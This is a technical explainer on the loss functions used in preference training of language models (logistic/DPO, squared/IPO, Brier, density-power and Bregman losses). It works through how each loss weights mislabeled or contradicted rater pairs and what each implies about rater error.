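# What preference-training losses assume about rater error

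## Preference labels, margins and the losses fitted to them

Preference training adjusts a language model's responses towards what people prefer, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. A person, or another model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some picks are wrong and others are close to random, so every method needs a rule for how much a single pick should change the model. That rule is part of the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

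### How a preference pair comes about

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one recorded as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to collect one. The rater sees both responses and marks a position on a scale, for instance from 1 (A is much better) to 5 (B is much better), with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight positions, which left no middle, so a rater who found the responses equally good still had to pick one. Before training, developers usually reduce the rating to a single bit that records which response won but not how strongly the rater preferred it.

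The label "chosen" is also only relative, since both responses may be wrong or both may be fine. Developers also create some pairs without asking a rater to compare the two responses. They can score responses one at a time and pair the best with a random worse one or, in mathematics, pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

### From labels to a margin

The classic next step is to fit a reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, r. Developers train it to score the chosen response above the rejected one, and only the difference counts:

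m = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

The margin m is the model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, so it is negative when the model's ranking contradicts the label. The standard loss is the logistic loss, ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)). If the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −1.5 and the loss is 1.70. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons that is also a theory of how raters err.

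RLHF then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to a reference model, usually the frozen copy it started from. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to skip the reward model. Below, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y) is the reference model's probability. The derivation has three steps.

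1. The best possible model under that objective has a known form: π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is a constant that depends only on the prompt.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.
3. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so Z drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other.

What remains is the margin of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

m = β · ( log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

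Substituting that into the logistic loss trains the language model directly on the pairs. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −85 to −80 and lowered that of the rejected one from −90 to −100. The log-ratios are +5 and −10, so the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 10) = 1.5 and the loss is again 0.20. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) calls the reward model's version of the margin explicit and the log-ratio version implicit, but the losses treat both the same way.

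When the language model starts as a copy of the reference model, every DPO margin starts at zero. The margin then measures how far the model has moved from the reference, not which response it now prefers. For example, a reference model might give the chosen response a log-probability of −90 and the rejected one −70, and training might bring them to −85 and −75. With β = 0.1, the margin is +1, yet the model is still about 22,000 times likelier to write the rejected response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats this as a failure mode of DPO, in which a model can reach low loss and still prefer the rejected response when the reference model disfavors the chosen one.

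The algebra does not require the logistic loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward modeling as binary classification, so any of the losses developed for that problem over several decades can be applied to the margin. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, which is zero above a fixed margin and rises linearly below it, gives SLiC. The only general condition is that the loss must slope downwards at m = 0, so that training moves a model with no preference towards the label. The designer chooses how strongly a pair affects training at other margins.

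### Gradient weight, link function, proper scoring rule

The gradient weight measures that pull. It is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, g(m) = −ℓ′(m). For the logistic loss it equals 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.18 at a margin of 1.5 and 0.82 at −1.5, so the pair that the model gets wrong pulls about four and a half times as hard. Rafailov and colleagues consider this an advantage, and report that a naive version without the weighting can make the language model degenerate. That comparison does not isolate how much weight the most contradicted pairs should get, because a constant weight also keeps pairs that the model already orders correctly pushing at full strength, and this alone might cause the damage.

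A link function turns a margin into the probability that a rater picks the chosen response. Many statisticians use the term for the inverse function, which turns probabilities into scores. The logistic link, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), maps a margin of 1.5 to 82 percent. A link based on the Gaussian distribution, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) discuss in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, maps the same margin to 93 percent.

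The choice of loss settles the link. Suppose a share q of raters would pick response A over response B, and let m be the margin in A's favor. Labels for A push the margin up with total force q · g(m), and labels for B push it down with (1 − q) · g(−m). The two forces cancel when

q = g(−m) / ( g(m) + g(−m) )

Reid and Williamson (2009) proved in *Composite Binary Losses* that, for a differentiable loss on margins, this is the only link that consistently converts margins to probabilities. The logistic loss yields σ(m). The exponential loss, e^(−m), yields 1/(1 + e^(−2m)), so a margin of 1.5 corresponds to 95 percent predicted agreement, compared with 82 percent under the logistic loss.

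A proper scoring rule is a loss on probabilities whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the definition for rewards to maximize; Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the two-outcome version as a loss, the form relevant here. If 70 percent of raters prefer A, the expected logarithmic loss is lower for a report of 0.7 (0.61) than for a report of 0.5 (0.69) or 0.9 (0.76). Under absolute error, a report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 and a report of 1.0 has an expected loss of only 0.30, so a model trained with that loss does best by reporting certainty even though three in ten raters disagree.

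DPO's loss combines the logarithmic rule with the logistic link. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places that combination in a much larger family and shows that any valid choice of loss and reward function in the family can be paired with any of the paper's models of human choice. It concludes that nobody needs to justify a training loss by one particular theory of how people choose. This is a fair objection to inferring a complete psychology of raters from a formula. But the gradient weight acts on every mislabeled pair whatever theory the developer holds, so choosing a loss still means choosing how training treats errors.

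### Slips, near-ties and differences of opinion

People who work with preference data use "noise" to mean at least three things. A prompt asking for the capital of Australia can illustrate all of them.

Suppose raters compare answers to a question about Australia's capital. In a slip, the rater compares "Canberra" with "Sydney" and marks Sydney through haste or a misreading, so the recorded label is wrong. In a near-tie, both responses say Canberra in slightly different words. There is no correct label, and the rater, who may not be allowed to mark a tie, picks one arbitrarily. In a difference of opinion, one response gives only the name and the other adds a paragraph on why the country built a new capital. Some raters want the short answer and others the long one, and each labels the pair correctly according to their own preference.

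*Diverging Preferences* (2024) shows that the last case is common. It takes 100 random examples of divergent labels from each of two datasets and sorts them by cause, finding disputes over length, format, taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise attributes disagreement to ambiguity, interpretation and plural values, rather than merely to measurement error.

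The distinction between rater error and disagreement changes what a developer should do. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a pipeline that deletes logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps disagreements, which it represents as a spread of possible rewards for each response. Treating the two alike can harm the reward model. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as pure text format.

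The flip rate, the share of recorded labels that point the wrong way, has a plain meaning only for slips. Near-ties and differences of opinion can both split a hundred raters evenly. Asking the same rater again would help tell them apart, since the rater may well change their answer on a near-tie but should repeat it on a matter of taste, but developers rarely do this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places labels on a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that the task itself helps to construct, to responses with no preference behind them, and concludes that the field has no tools yet for locating a given label on it.

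The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish differences between raters from randomness in the comparison. Sun and colleagues derive it from raters who each judge consistently but have different biases, and note that it also follows from fixed scores and a random comparison. A predicted probability of 60 percent is therefore consistent with either assumption.

### One label or many

Let the vote share, q, be the probability that a rater drawn from the pool picks a given response. If ten people label a pair and seven pick A, a developer can estimate q for A at 0.7, and a logistic loss over all ten labels is minimized at a margin of log(7/3), or about 0.85. If only one person labels the pair, the data provide no such estimate. The loss takes the recorded order and the model's margin as inputs, and that label alone would push a logistic margin up without limit. In practice, the other pairs,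 the model's limited flexibility and the end of training limit the margin.

Each pair of responses usually gets only one label. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling, where each response typically appears in a single comparison, with the public arenas that rank chatbots, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons and each took part in over 26,000 on average. A reward model's margin on a pair is therefore an estimate, based on similar pairs, of how raters would have split on it.

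"Confidently labeled" can therefore mean either that raters agree, with q near 0 or 1, or that the model's margin is far from zero. One can easily be true without the other. Raters may be unanimous about a pair whose margin is near zero, perhaps because the rejected response contains a subtle factual error, and a model may show a large margin on a pair that raters would disagree about. Similarly, "ambiguous" can mean either that raters are split or that the margin is near zero.

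### Three reference pairs

Three example pairs are used to compare the losses: a contradicted pair with a margin of −4, an ambiguous pair with a margin of 0, and an agreeing pair with a margin of +4. "Ambiguous" here means ambiguous to the model, whatever raters think. In DPO with β = 0.1, a margin of −4 means that training has shifted the two log-probabilities against the label by a combined 40. Small shifts per token can add up to this over responses of several hundred tokens. No DPO pair starts at −4, and a pair becomes contradicted because of what the model learns from other pairs.

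The table compares the logistic loss with the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^m)², which is the squared error of the predicted probability under the logistic link. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss among the classification losses that nobody had yet turned into a preference method. Both losses come from strictly proper scoring rules, so their expected values are minimized at the same probabilities.

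| Pair | Margin | Predicted probability of the recorded label | Logistic gradient weight | Savage gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.035 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Agreeing | +4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0006 |

Under the logistic loss, the contradicted pair produces a gradient twice as large as the ambiguous pair's. Under the Savage loss, its gradient is only about a seventh as large. Both losses would lead to the same probabilities given unlimited labels, but they differ in which pairs influence the model most during training.

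Which of the three pairs should move the model depends on what we assume about raters. The contradicted pair is the hard one, because a margin of −4 has several possible explanations. The rater may have slipped, may hold a minority taste, or may be right where the model is wrong, in which case this is the most useful of the three pairs. Suppose raters slip on 5 percent of pairs regardless of content, and the model is correct that a careful rater would have chosen this response 1.8 percent of the time. Then the label on the contradicted pair has about a 74 percent chance of being a slip, compared with 5 percent for the ambiguous pair and 0.1 percent for the agreeing one. If raters never slip, the same label is sound evidence that the model has something to learn. The 74 percent also depends on the accuracy of the 1.8 percent, which came from a half-trained model that learned from the same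 raters.

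## What logistic and squared losses assume about rater error

The logistic loss suits raters who often err on near-ties but almost never on clear cases. Random slips do not follow that pattern, since a hasty rater can misread an easy pair as readily as a hard one.

### Bradley-Terry as a theory of errors

Give each response a true quality r, and suppose that a rater perceives that quality plus some error b of their own. The rater picks A over B when A looks better to them:

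r(A) + b(A) > r(B) + b(B)

This is the same as r(A) − r(B) > b(B) − b(A). If b(B) − b(A) follows the standard logistic distribution, the chance that it falls below t is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The chance of picking A is therefore σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. When a rater compares A with B, B with C and A with C, all three error differences have to follow this distribution. Sun and colleagues note that they do if the error on every response independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with the same spread.

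*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats a response's quality as a random variable and recovers Bradley-Terry as the special case in which every response's quality has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. Bradley-Terry therefore can't represent a response that half the raters love and half hate, because that would need a distribution with two peaks and a Gumbel distribution has only one.

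The formula implies that raters pick the worse response 50 percent of the time when the gap is 0, 27 percent when it is 1, 12 percent when it is 2, and 0.7 percent when it is 5. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the qualities of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raters label only about 67 percent of pairs correctly. With a standard deviation of about 3.2, they label 84 percent correctly. So a third of the labels in a dataset can be wrong even if raters make no slips, and the logistic loss would still be the right one to use.

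How a loss treats contradicted pairs depends on how fast the assumed error rate falls as the gap grows. Replacing logistic noise with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation lowers the chance of an error at a gap of 8 from about one in 3,000 to about one in 190,000. A contradicted label at a large gap is therefore far more surprising under Gaussian noise, and the gradient weight of the matching loss keeps growing roughly in proportion to the margin as the margin becomes more negative.

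The logistic loss is milder. Its gradient weight is 1/(1 + e^m) = σ(−m), which is the probability the model gives to the opposite label. The weight never exceeds 1, but it is close to 1 for every pair whose label the model gives a very low probability.

### Random flips compress the clear cases most

Now add slips. Suppose raters follow Bradley-Terry, and then a share ε of the labels flips at random. If a share q of raters would pick A, the recorded vote share is

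q′ = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

With ε at 10 percent, recorded vote shares can only lie between 10 and 90 percent, however obvious the pair. A logistic loss on many labels for one pair settles where σ(m) equals q′:

| True margin | True vote share | Recorded vote share | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 2.14 |

The near-tie loses 22 percent of its margin, and the clear case loses 57 percent. No pair's fitted margin can exceed log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, so the fit barely distinguishes a good answer from an excellent one.

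The responses keep their order, because q′ still rises with q. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This is true when a developer samples several responses and keeps the best, but RLHF with a penalty also uses the size of the margin between responses. With β = 1, a margin of 5 multiplies the odds of the better response by 148, while a margin of 2.14 multiplies them by 8.5.

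Random flips can also turn data that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly into data that do not. Suppose A beats B by a true margin of 3, and B beats C by 3, so A beats C by 6. After 10 percent of the votes are flipped at random, the recorded vote shares correspond to margins of 1.83 for A over B, 1.83 for B over C, and 2.18 for A over C. But a reward model gives each response one number, so its margin for A over C has to equal the sum of the other two, 3.67, and no set of rewards can match all three vote shares.

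### What proper losses with a logistic link have in common

We can test whether another scoring rule would undo this by considering every proper loss that keeps the logistic link. Reid and Williamson's result on margin losses gives the link as g(−m)/(g(m) + g(−m)). The constraint on g then follows in three steps.

1. Set that expression equal to σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and multiply out. What remains is g(−m) = e^m · g(m).
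2. Define v(m) = g(m)/σ(−m), which is the same as g(m)(1 + e^m). Substituting −m and using step 1 gives v(−m) = v(m), so v depends only on the size of the margin.
3. Therefore g(m) = v(|m|) · σ(−m).

Conversely, any positive function v gives a strictly proper loss. So once a developer has settled on the logistic link, choosing a scoring rule only means choosing v. The logistic loss has v = 1. The Savage loss, which statisticians call the Brier score, has v = 2p(1 − p), where p = σ(m). Reid and Williamson also list a loss from boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers. This loss, 2e^(−m/2), is the exponential loss rescaled to fit the logistic link, and it has v = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

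| Loss | v as the margin grows | g at −4 | g at 0 | g at +4 | Contradicted pull ÷ ambiguous pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | constant | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 2.0 |
| Brier | falls | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0.14 |
| Stretched exponential | rises | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 7.4 |

These three losses treat a contradicted pair very differently relative to an ambiguous one, but the ratio between the contradicted pair and the agreeing pair is e^4, or about 55, in every row. A proper loss with this link cannot reduce the influence of a confident disagreement without reducing that of equally confident agreements by the same factor.

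They also share an optimum. If a share q of recorded labels favors A, the slope of the expected loss with respect to A's margin is

v(|m|) · (σ(m) − q)

This is zero only where σ(m) = q. The function v changes the size of the slope but not where it reaches zero. Here q is the recorded vote share, including slips. With 10 percent random flips and plenty of labels, the Brier score fits m = 0.78 and m = 2.14, the same values as the logistic loss.

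No choice of v, including one described as robust, removes label noise if the model can give every pair its own margin, labels are unlimited and training runs to convergence. Gans reaches the same view from economics, arguing that strictly proper losses all reward the truthful report, so the choice between them matters through frictions in learning, such as regularization and early stopping.

### Where the scoring rule starts to matter

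Actual training has many obstacles, starting with the model's limited capacity. Suppose again that A, B and C have true margins of 3 (A over B), 3 (B over C) and 6 (A over C), and that 10 percent of labels are flipped. No rewards match all three vote shares, so the two losses fit different rewards. With unlimited labels, split equally among the pairs, the reward gap between A and B, and between B and C, is 1.46 under the logistic loss and 1.70 under the Brier score. Both are far below 3, but the Brier score comes closer because it gives less weight to the A-versus-C comparison, whose margin is shrunk most by the flips.

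The conflict can be much worse than that. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs vote shares for four responses in which a beats b 49 percent of the time and b beats d 98 percent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, a would then beat d about 98 percent of the time, but in the example it does so only 13 percent of the time. A logistic fit to these shares gives a negative average reward gap between two groups of responses, although the paper's measure of bias, computed from the true preferences, is positive.

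Limited data and training time also matter. With one label per pair, a large enough model can eventually memorize every label, including the wrong ones, so the result depends heavily on which labels it learns first. As a rough illustration, suppose each pair's margin rises at a speed equal to its gradient weight, pairs do not affect one another, and each run stops when a pair that began at 0 reaches a margin of 1. A contradicted pair that began at −4 then ends at about −1.5 under the logistic loss, but only −3.8 under the Brier score. The slower rise under the Brier score protects the model if the label was a mistake, but it also keeps the model from learning much from the label if the rater was right.

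So v does act as a kind of noise model, but only for a learner that cannot or does not finish the job.

### Squared error on probabilities

Two quite different losses go by the name "squared". The Brier score, which is (1 − p)² for a single recorded label, squares the error of the predicted probability. Its gradient weight is

g(m) = 2p(1 − p)²

The pull peaks at p = 1/3, a margin of about −0.7, and falls back towards zero as the margin becomes more negative. A loss with this shape is called redescending. Labels to which the model assigns a moderately low probability affect training the most, while those with a probability near zero have almost no effect. Losses in the density-power family let a developer tune how quickly the pull fades.

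Unlike logistic loss, squared loss on the predicted preference probability is not convex in the difference between the model's scores. Reid and Williamson show that the expected loss on a single pair has no local minimum other than the global one, since its slope changes sign only once. But a sum over many pairs can have several local minima, so a model that starts out badly wrong about a group of pairs may stay wrong.

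*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the fraction of raters who preferred each response. It uses squared error because it aims to reproduce those fractions "rather than denoise them", a reason that has little to do with slips. That aim is sensible where raters hold different opinions, but it doesn't require squared error. Logistic loss on the same fractions has the same optimum, and the paper's general formula allows any proper loss. The change in target comes from having several raters' votes per pair instead of one.

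### Squared error on margins

The other squared loss skips probabilities and squares the margin's distance from a target. It comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, who call the method identity preference optimization, or IPO. With the margin defined as in DPO, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

ℓ(m) = (m − ½)²

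Tang and colleagues write the squared loss with a target of 1, which only changes the scale of β. With a target of 1/2, the gradient weight is 1 − 2m, which gives 9, 1 and −7 on the reference pairs. The last weight is negative because the agreeing pair's margin has overshot the target, so the loss pushes it back down.

If a share q of labels favors A, the expected loss is q(m − ½)² + (1 − q)(m + ½)², and setting its derivative to zero gives

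m = q − ½

The fitted margin is linear in the vote share, equal to ½ when raters are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split. As a model of rater error, this corresponds to uniform noise over a fixed range, so raters make no errors once the quality gap exceeds half a unit.

Azar and colleagues intended the squared loss to train a language model to maximize the probability that raters prefer its responses to some alternative, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. They did not intend it as a theory of rater error. The reward this implies for a response is its average win rate against the alternatives, which is meaningful whether or not Bradley-Terry holds. *Differential Voting* (2026) goes further and treats every preference loss as a voting rule that combines the judgments of raters who disagree, without trying to correct them. That is surely the better description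 when raters differ in opinion. However, the paper's results concern only the optimum with unlimited data, not which labels influence the model most during training.

Random flips do far less harm here than under the logistic loss. Flip a share ε of the labels on a pair, and the expected loss for an originally correct label becomes

(1 − ε)(m − ½)² + ε(m + ½)² = m² − (1 − 2ε)m + ¼

Without flips, the loss would be m² − m + ¼. Flips shrink only the middle term, so the best margin shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. If a model can multiply all its margins by a constant, its best margins across a whole dataset shrink by the same factor, even if its capacity is limited. With 10 percent flips, every margin is 80 percent of its clean value, in near-ties and clear cases alike, and the margins between A, B and C still add up. A developer would get the same result from clean labels by raising β by a quarter.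 Anyone who tunes β on held-out prompts therefore corrects for random flips without knowing the flip rate.

That guarantee concerns averages over many labels. Under the squared loss, the pull from a single mislabeled pair has no upper limit. At a margin of −4 it is nine times that of an ambiguous pair (margin 0), and at −10 it is 21 times, while under the logistic loss it never exceeds twice. In ordinary regression, an extreme data point can cause a large error, but here the target is always ½ or −½, so large errors come only from extreme margins. Between −½ and ½, where a margin m still corresponds to a probability p = m + ½, the pull equals 2(1 − p), which matches the logistic loss up to the factor of 2. One mislabeled pair has outsized influence only when the model's log-ratios go well beyond that range, as they might on long responses.

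### When every label looks unanimous

Azar and colleagues built IPO because they thought DPO gives too much weight to unanimous preferences, not to deal with flipped labels. They describe a family of objectives that maximize an increasing function Ψ of the probability that raters prefer a response. If Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). On that scale, going from 99 to 99.9 percent agreement counts as much as going from 50 to 91 percent.

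At 100 percent agreement, the log-odds are infinite. The best model then never produces the losing response, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model has no effect. Even if raters are rarely unanimous, small samples of their labels often are. If 80 percent of raters prefer A, three labels will all favor A about half the time, and a single label is always "unanimous". Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF largely avoids this problem because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite, whereas DPO has no separate reward model to regularize.

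IPO replaces the log-odds with q itself, which cannot exceed 1. With two responses, a reference model that gives each a probability of ½, and raters who always prefer the first, DPO ends up giving the first response a probability of 1 for every β. IPO ends up giving it a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 for β = 0.1, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.51 for β = 10.

The paper's experiments are small tests of the same kind, with three or four possible responses and no language model.

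- **One response wins everything.** With one label for each of the three pairs (a over b, b over c, a over c), DPO put all its probability on a at every penalty strength. IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.
- **One response never wins.** Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove such a response to probability zero. The dataset they print, however, contains only a over b and b over a. DPO's loss on those two labels does not involve the third response at all, so the printed set is probably a mistake.
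- **Preferences that run in circles.** With four responses, IPO chose the one that beats each of the others 75 percent of the time. DPO chose another, which beats one rival 99 percent of the time but loses to the other two 75 percent of the time.

Azar and colleagues attribute the last result to the log-odds, which exaggerate the 99 percent. That explanation is hard to accept, because if every pair comes up equally often, a logistic fit ranks responses by their average win rate, and the fourth response leads by 69 percent to 50. Something else would then have to explain DPO's choice, perhaps the sample or the length of training.

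The basic argument is sound for unconnected responses. In a language model, training on other pairs and stopping training also limit the margins, so how much the problem affects DPO in practice depends on how much the model shares across pairs and how long it trains.

### Comparing the losses in training

Tang and colleagues classify these losses by what they do once a pair's margin is large and positive. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep increasing the margin, but with a shrinking gradient. The hinge loss and a truncated version of the squared loss have no gradient there, and the squared loss reduces the margin. At a given β, the losses that stop increasing the margin or reduce it hold the model closer to the reference. Contradicted labels fall at the other end of the curve, where the margin is large and negative, and how strict a loss is at one end doesn't determine how strict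 it is at the other.

Every DPO run begins with margins of zero, and near zero the smooth losses behave almost alike. Each approximates a squared loss whose penalty strength is β times the ratio |ℓ″(0)/ℓ′(0)|. That ratio is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for both the logistic and the Savage loss. Up to an overall factor of two, the logistic and Savage losses behave the same at first and differ only once some margins have grown.

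The experiments used a public dataset of summaries with human preference labels. In the first set, an 11-billion-parameter preference model acted as the judge, and Tang and colleagues trained with each loss at many values of β for 20,000 steps. For all the losses, the win rate rose and then fell with distance from the reference model, following similar curves with similar peaks. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for most of the rest. The exponential loss also did best at about 10, even though its ratio at zero is 1, as it is for the two squared losses, so the local approximation does not fully explain the differences in the best β. In the second set, Google's PaLM 2 compared 2,000 summaries with those of a fixed opponent, and the losses again performed about equally when β was well chosen.

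That near-tie is informative because the list includes losses that treat badly contradicted pairs in opposite ways. At a margin of −4, the exponential loss has a gradient 55 times as large as at 0, while the Savage loss has one about a seventh as large. If badly contradicted pairs had been common and important in this data, one of the two should have performed worse. Perhaps few margins got that low, or a well-chosen β made up for the difference. Tang and colleagues did not flip any labels on purpose, so their result covers ordinary label noise in one summarization dataset and is little evidence about heavier noise.

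### Does a loss imply a theory of raters?

So far each loss has come with an assumption about rater error: logistic noise for DPO, evenly spread noise for IPO. The main theorem of Zhou and colleagues seems to break this link, because it lets a developer pair any valid loss with any of the paper's models of choice. Suppose the training loss is a strictly increasing function ψ of minus the margin, and a strictly increasing function F turns margins into choice probabilities. For any such ψ and F, there is a strictly proper loss on probabilities that gives exactly ψ when combined with F. Their theory of choice also lets raters decline to choose, which Bradley-Terry does not.

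The theorem covers non-convex losses such as the Savage loss. It excludes the IPO loss, which is not monotonic because it falls until the margin reaches ½ and then rises.

The result refutes the claim that using the logistic loss commits a developer to assuming Gumbel-distributed errors, since many theories of choice are compatible with the same formula. But it proves less than it may seem to about a trained model's probabilities. A proper loss on probabilities has two halves, one for when A wins and one for when B wins. Zhou and colleagues start from the first half and construct a second to match it. Preference training never uses that second half. When B wins, it swaps the two responses and applies the first half again. Unless the constructed half mirrors the first, the developer is minimizing a different loss from the one proved to be proper.

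Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer A, and a developer trains with the logistic loss but believes rater noise is Gaussian. Under the theorem, the two are compatible. Training still settles where the opposing pulls from the labels cancel, at a margin of log(7/3), or about 0.85, which the Gaussian link converts to 80 percent. Only the logistic link returns 70 percent, as Reid and Williamson's result requires. The theorem justifies the loss without a choice model, but the margin at which the pulls cancel still determines the link.

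A loss still determines how vote shares become margins and how strongly each label affects training, even though it does not determine why raters err. If the true link has a different shape from the one the loss assumes, a scalar reward model will have to compromise, as it did with A, B and C. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops the assumption of a known link, as econometricians have done for yes-or-no choices since the 1980s.

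In a toy experiment, Zhou and colleagues changed only the left-hand side of the exponential loss, so that the pull rises to a maximum and then fades as the margin becomes more negative. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with each of three versions and had a Gemini model compare the responses with those of a model trained on the plain exponential loss. The versions whose pull peaked at 1.5 and 3 won 53.0 and 54.5 percent of comparisons, and the version that peaked at 5 won 44.6 percent. The direction of these results fits the idea that pull that keeps growing on contradicted pairs does harm. But the percentages are averages of two runs, the plain exponential loss is about the most extreme baseline available, and nobody knows how many of the labels were wrong.

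## What power-divergence losses do with contradicted pairs

The logistic loss gives contradicted pairs almost its maximum pull on the model, while the Brier score gives them almost none. In 1998, Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones published a family of losses that connects the two through a single exponent. Preference researchers have applied this family to the probability of the recorded label, which weakens the pull of contradicted pairs, and to the odds against the label, which makes that pull grow exponentially.

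### Powers of the label's probability

Basu and his co-authors wanted to fit distributions to data with outliers. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which corresponds to logarithmic loss, has no protection against observations to which the model assigns almost no probability. Their method multiplies each observation's influence on the fit by the model's probability for it, raised to a power α, and adds a term that corrects the bias this weighting would otherwise cause.

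For a preference pair, let p = σ(m) be the model's probability for the recorded label. The density-power loss is then

ℓ = p^(1+α) + (1 − p)^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) · p^α + 1/α

Two steps give the gradient weight.

1. The derivative with respect to p is (1 + α)[p^α − (1 − p)^α − p^(α−1)].
2. The probability p rises with the margin at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying by that rate and changing the sign gives

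g(m) = (1 + α)[p^α(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)^(1+α)]

At α = 0 this reduces to 1 − p, the logistic weight. At α = 1 it is 4p(1 − p)², twice the Brier weight. For any α above 0, both terms vanish as p goes to zero, so the loss redescends. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight starts to fall earlier for larger α, peaking at a margin of about −2.2 for α = 0.1, −1.0 for α = 0.5 and −0.7 for α = 1.

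Dividing g(m) by 1 − p gives an expression symmetric in p and 1 − p. The density-power losses are therefore proper losses with a logistic link, so any protection they give against flips can only come from limited data, limited capacity or early stopping.

### Powers of the odds against the label

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bregman preference optimization (BPO). BPO trains the model's odds against the recorded label, R = e^(−m), to match the odds among raters, which are the share who would reverse the label divided by the share who would confirm it. The model's R is 1 for an ambiguous pair and 54.6 for a contradicted pair with a margin m of −4.

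A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch. It takes a convex function h, draws the tangent at the model's R, and measures how far h lies above that tangent at the true R. Nobody knows the true odds for a pair with one label, but swapping the two responses in one term removes them from the formula. What remains is the average over recorded labels of

h′(R) · R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

One choice of h gives DPO. Another, built from the power R^(1+λ), gives Basu's family in terms of odds. Kim and colleagues divide it by a constant so that its pull at the start of training equals DPO's, and call the result the scaled Basu's power divergence, or SBA. Its gradient with respect to R has the size (R^λ + R^(−λ−1))/4. To get the gradient weight, we multiply by R, because that is how fast R falls as the margin rises:

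g(m) = ( e^(−(λ+1)m) + e^(λm) ) / 4

No value of λ makes the weight redescend. Replacing λ with −1 − λ swaps the two terms, so the mildest case is the midpoint, λ = −½, where the weight is e^(−m/2)/2. This is half the weight from the boosting loss 2e^(−m/2), so it still grows exponentially on contradicted pairs. Kim and colleagues describe λ = −0.5 as closely resembling DPO, which is fair near R = 1 but not for contradicted pairs.

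| Loss | g at −4 | g at 0 | g at +4 | Contradicted pull ÷ ambiguous pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density power, α = 0 (logistic) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 2.0 |
| Density power, α = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.013 | 1.4 |
| Density power, α = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.42 |
| Density power, α = 1 (Brier) | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| SBA, λ = −½ | 3.7 | 0.50 | 0.068 | 7.4 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | 13.9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 28 |
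| SBA, λ = 1 | 745 | 0.50 | 13.6 | 1,490 |

A contradicted label has a probability near zero, and the odds against it are 54.6 to 1. The two halves of the table differ because raising that probability to a positive power gives a small number, while raising those odds to a positive power gives a large one.

SBA is also unusual on pairs where the model already agrees with the label. When λ is above 0, its pull on these pairs eventually grows as the margin becomes more positive, so the loss on a single label has no lower limit. Kim and colleagues find that larger values of λ spread the margins more widely, and suggest that this explains the method's gains.

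### BPO's results

Kim and colleagues prove that every loss in the family has the same optimum as DPO if the model has enough capacity. Any advantage over DPO must therefore come from how training falls short of that optimum.

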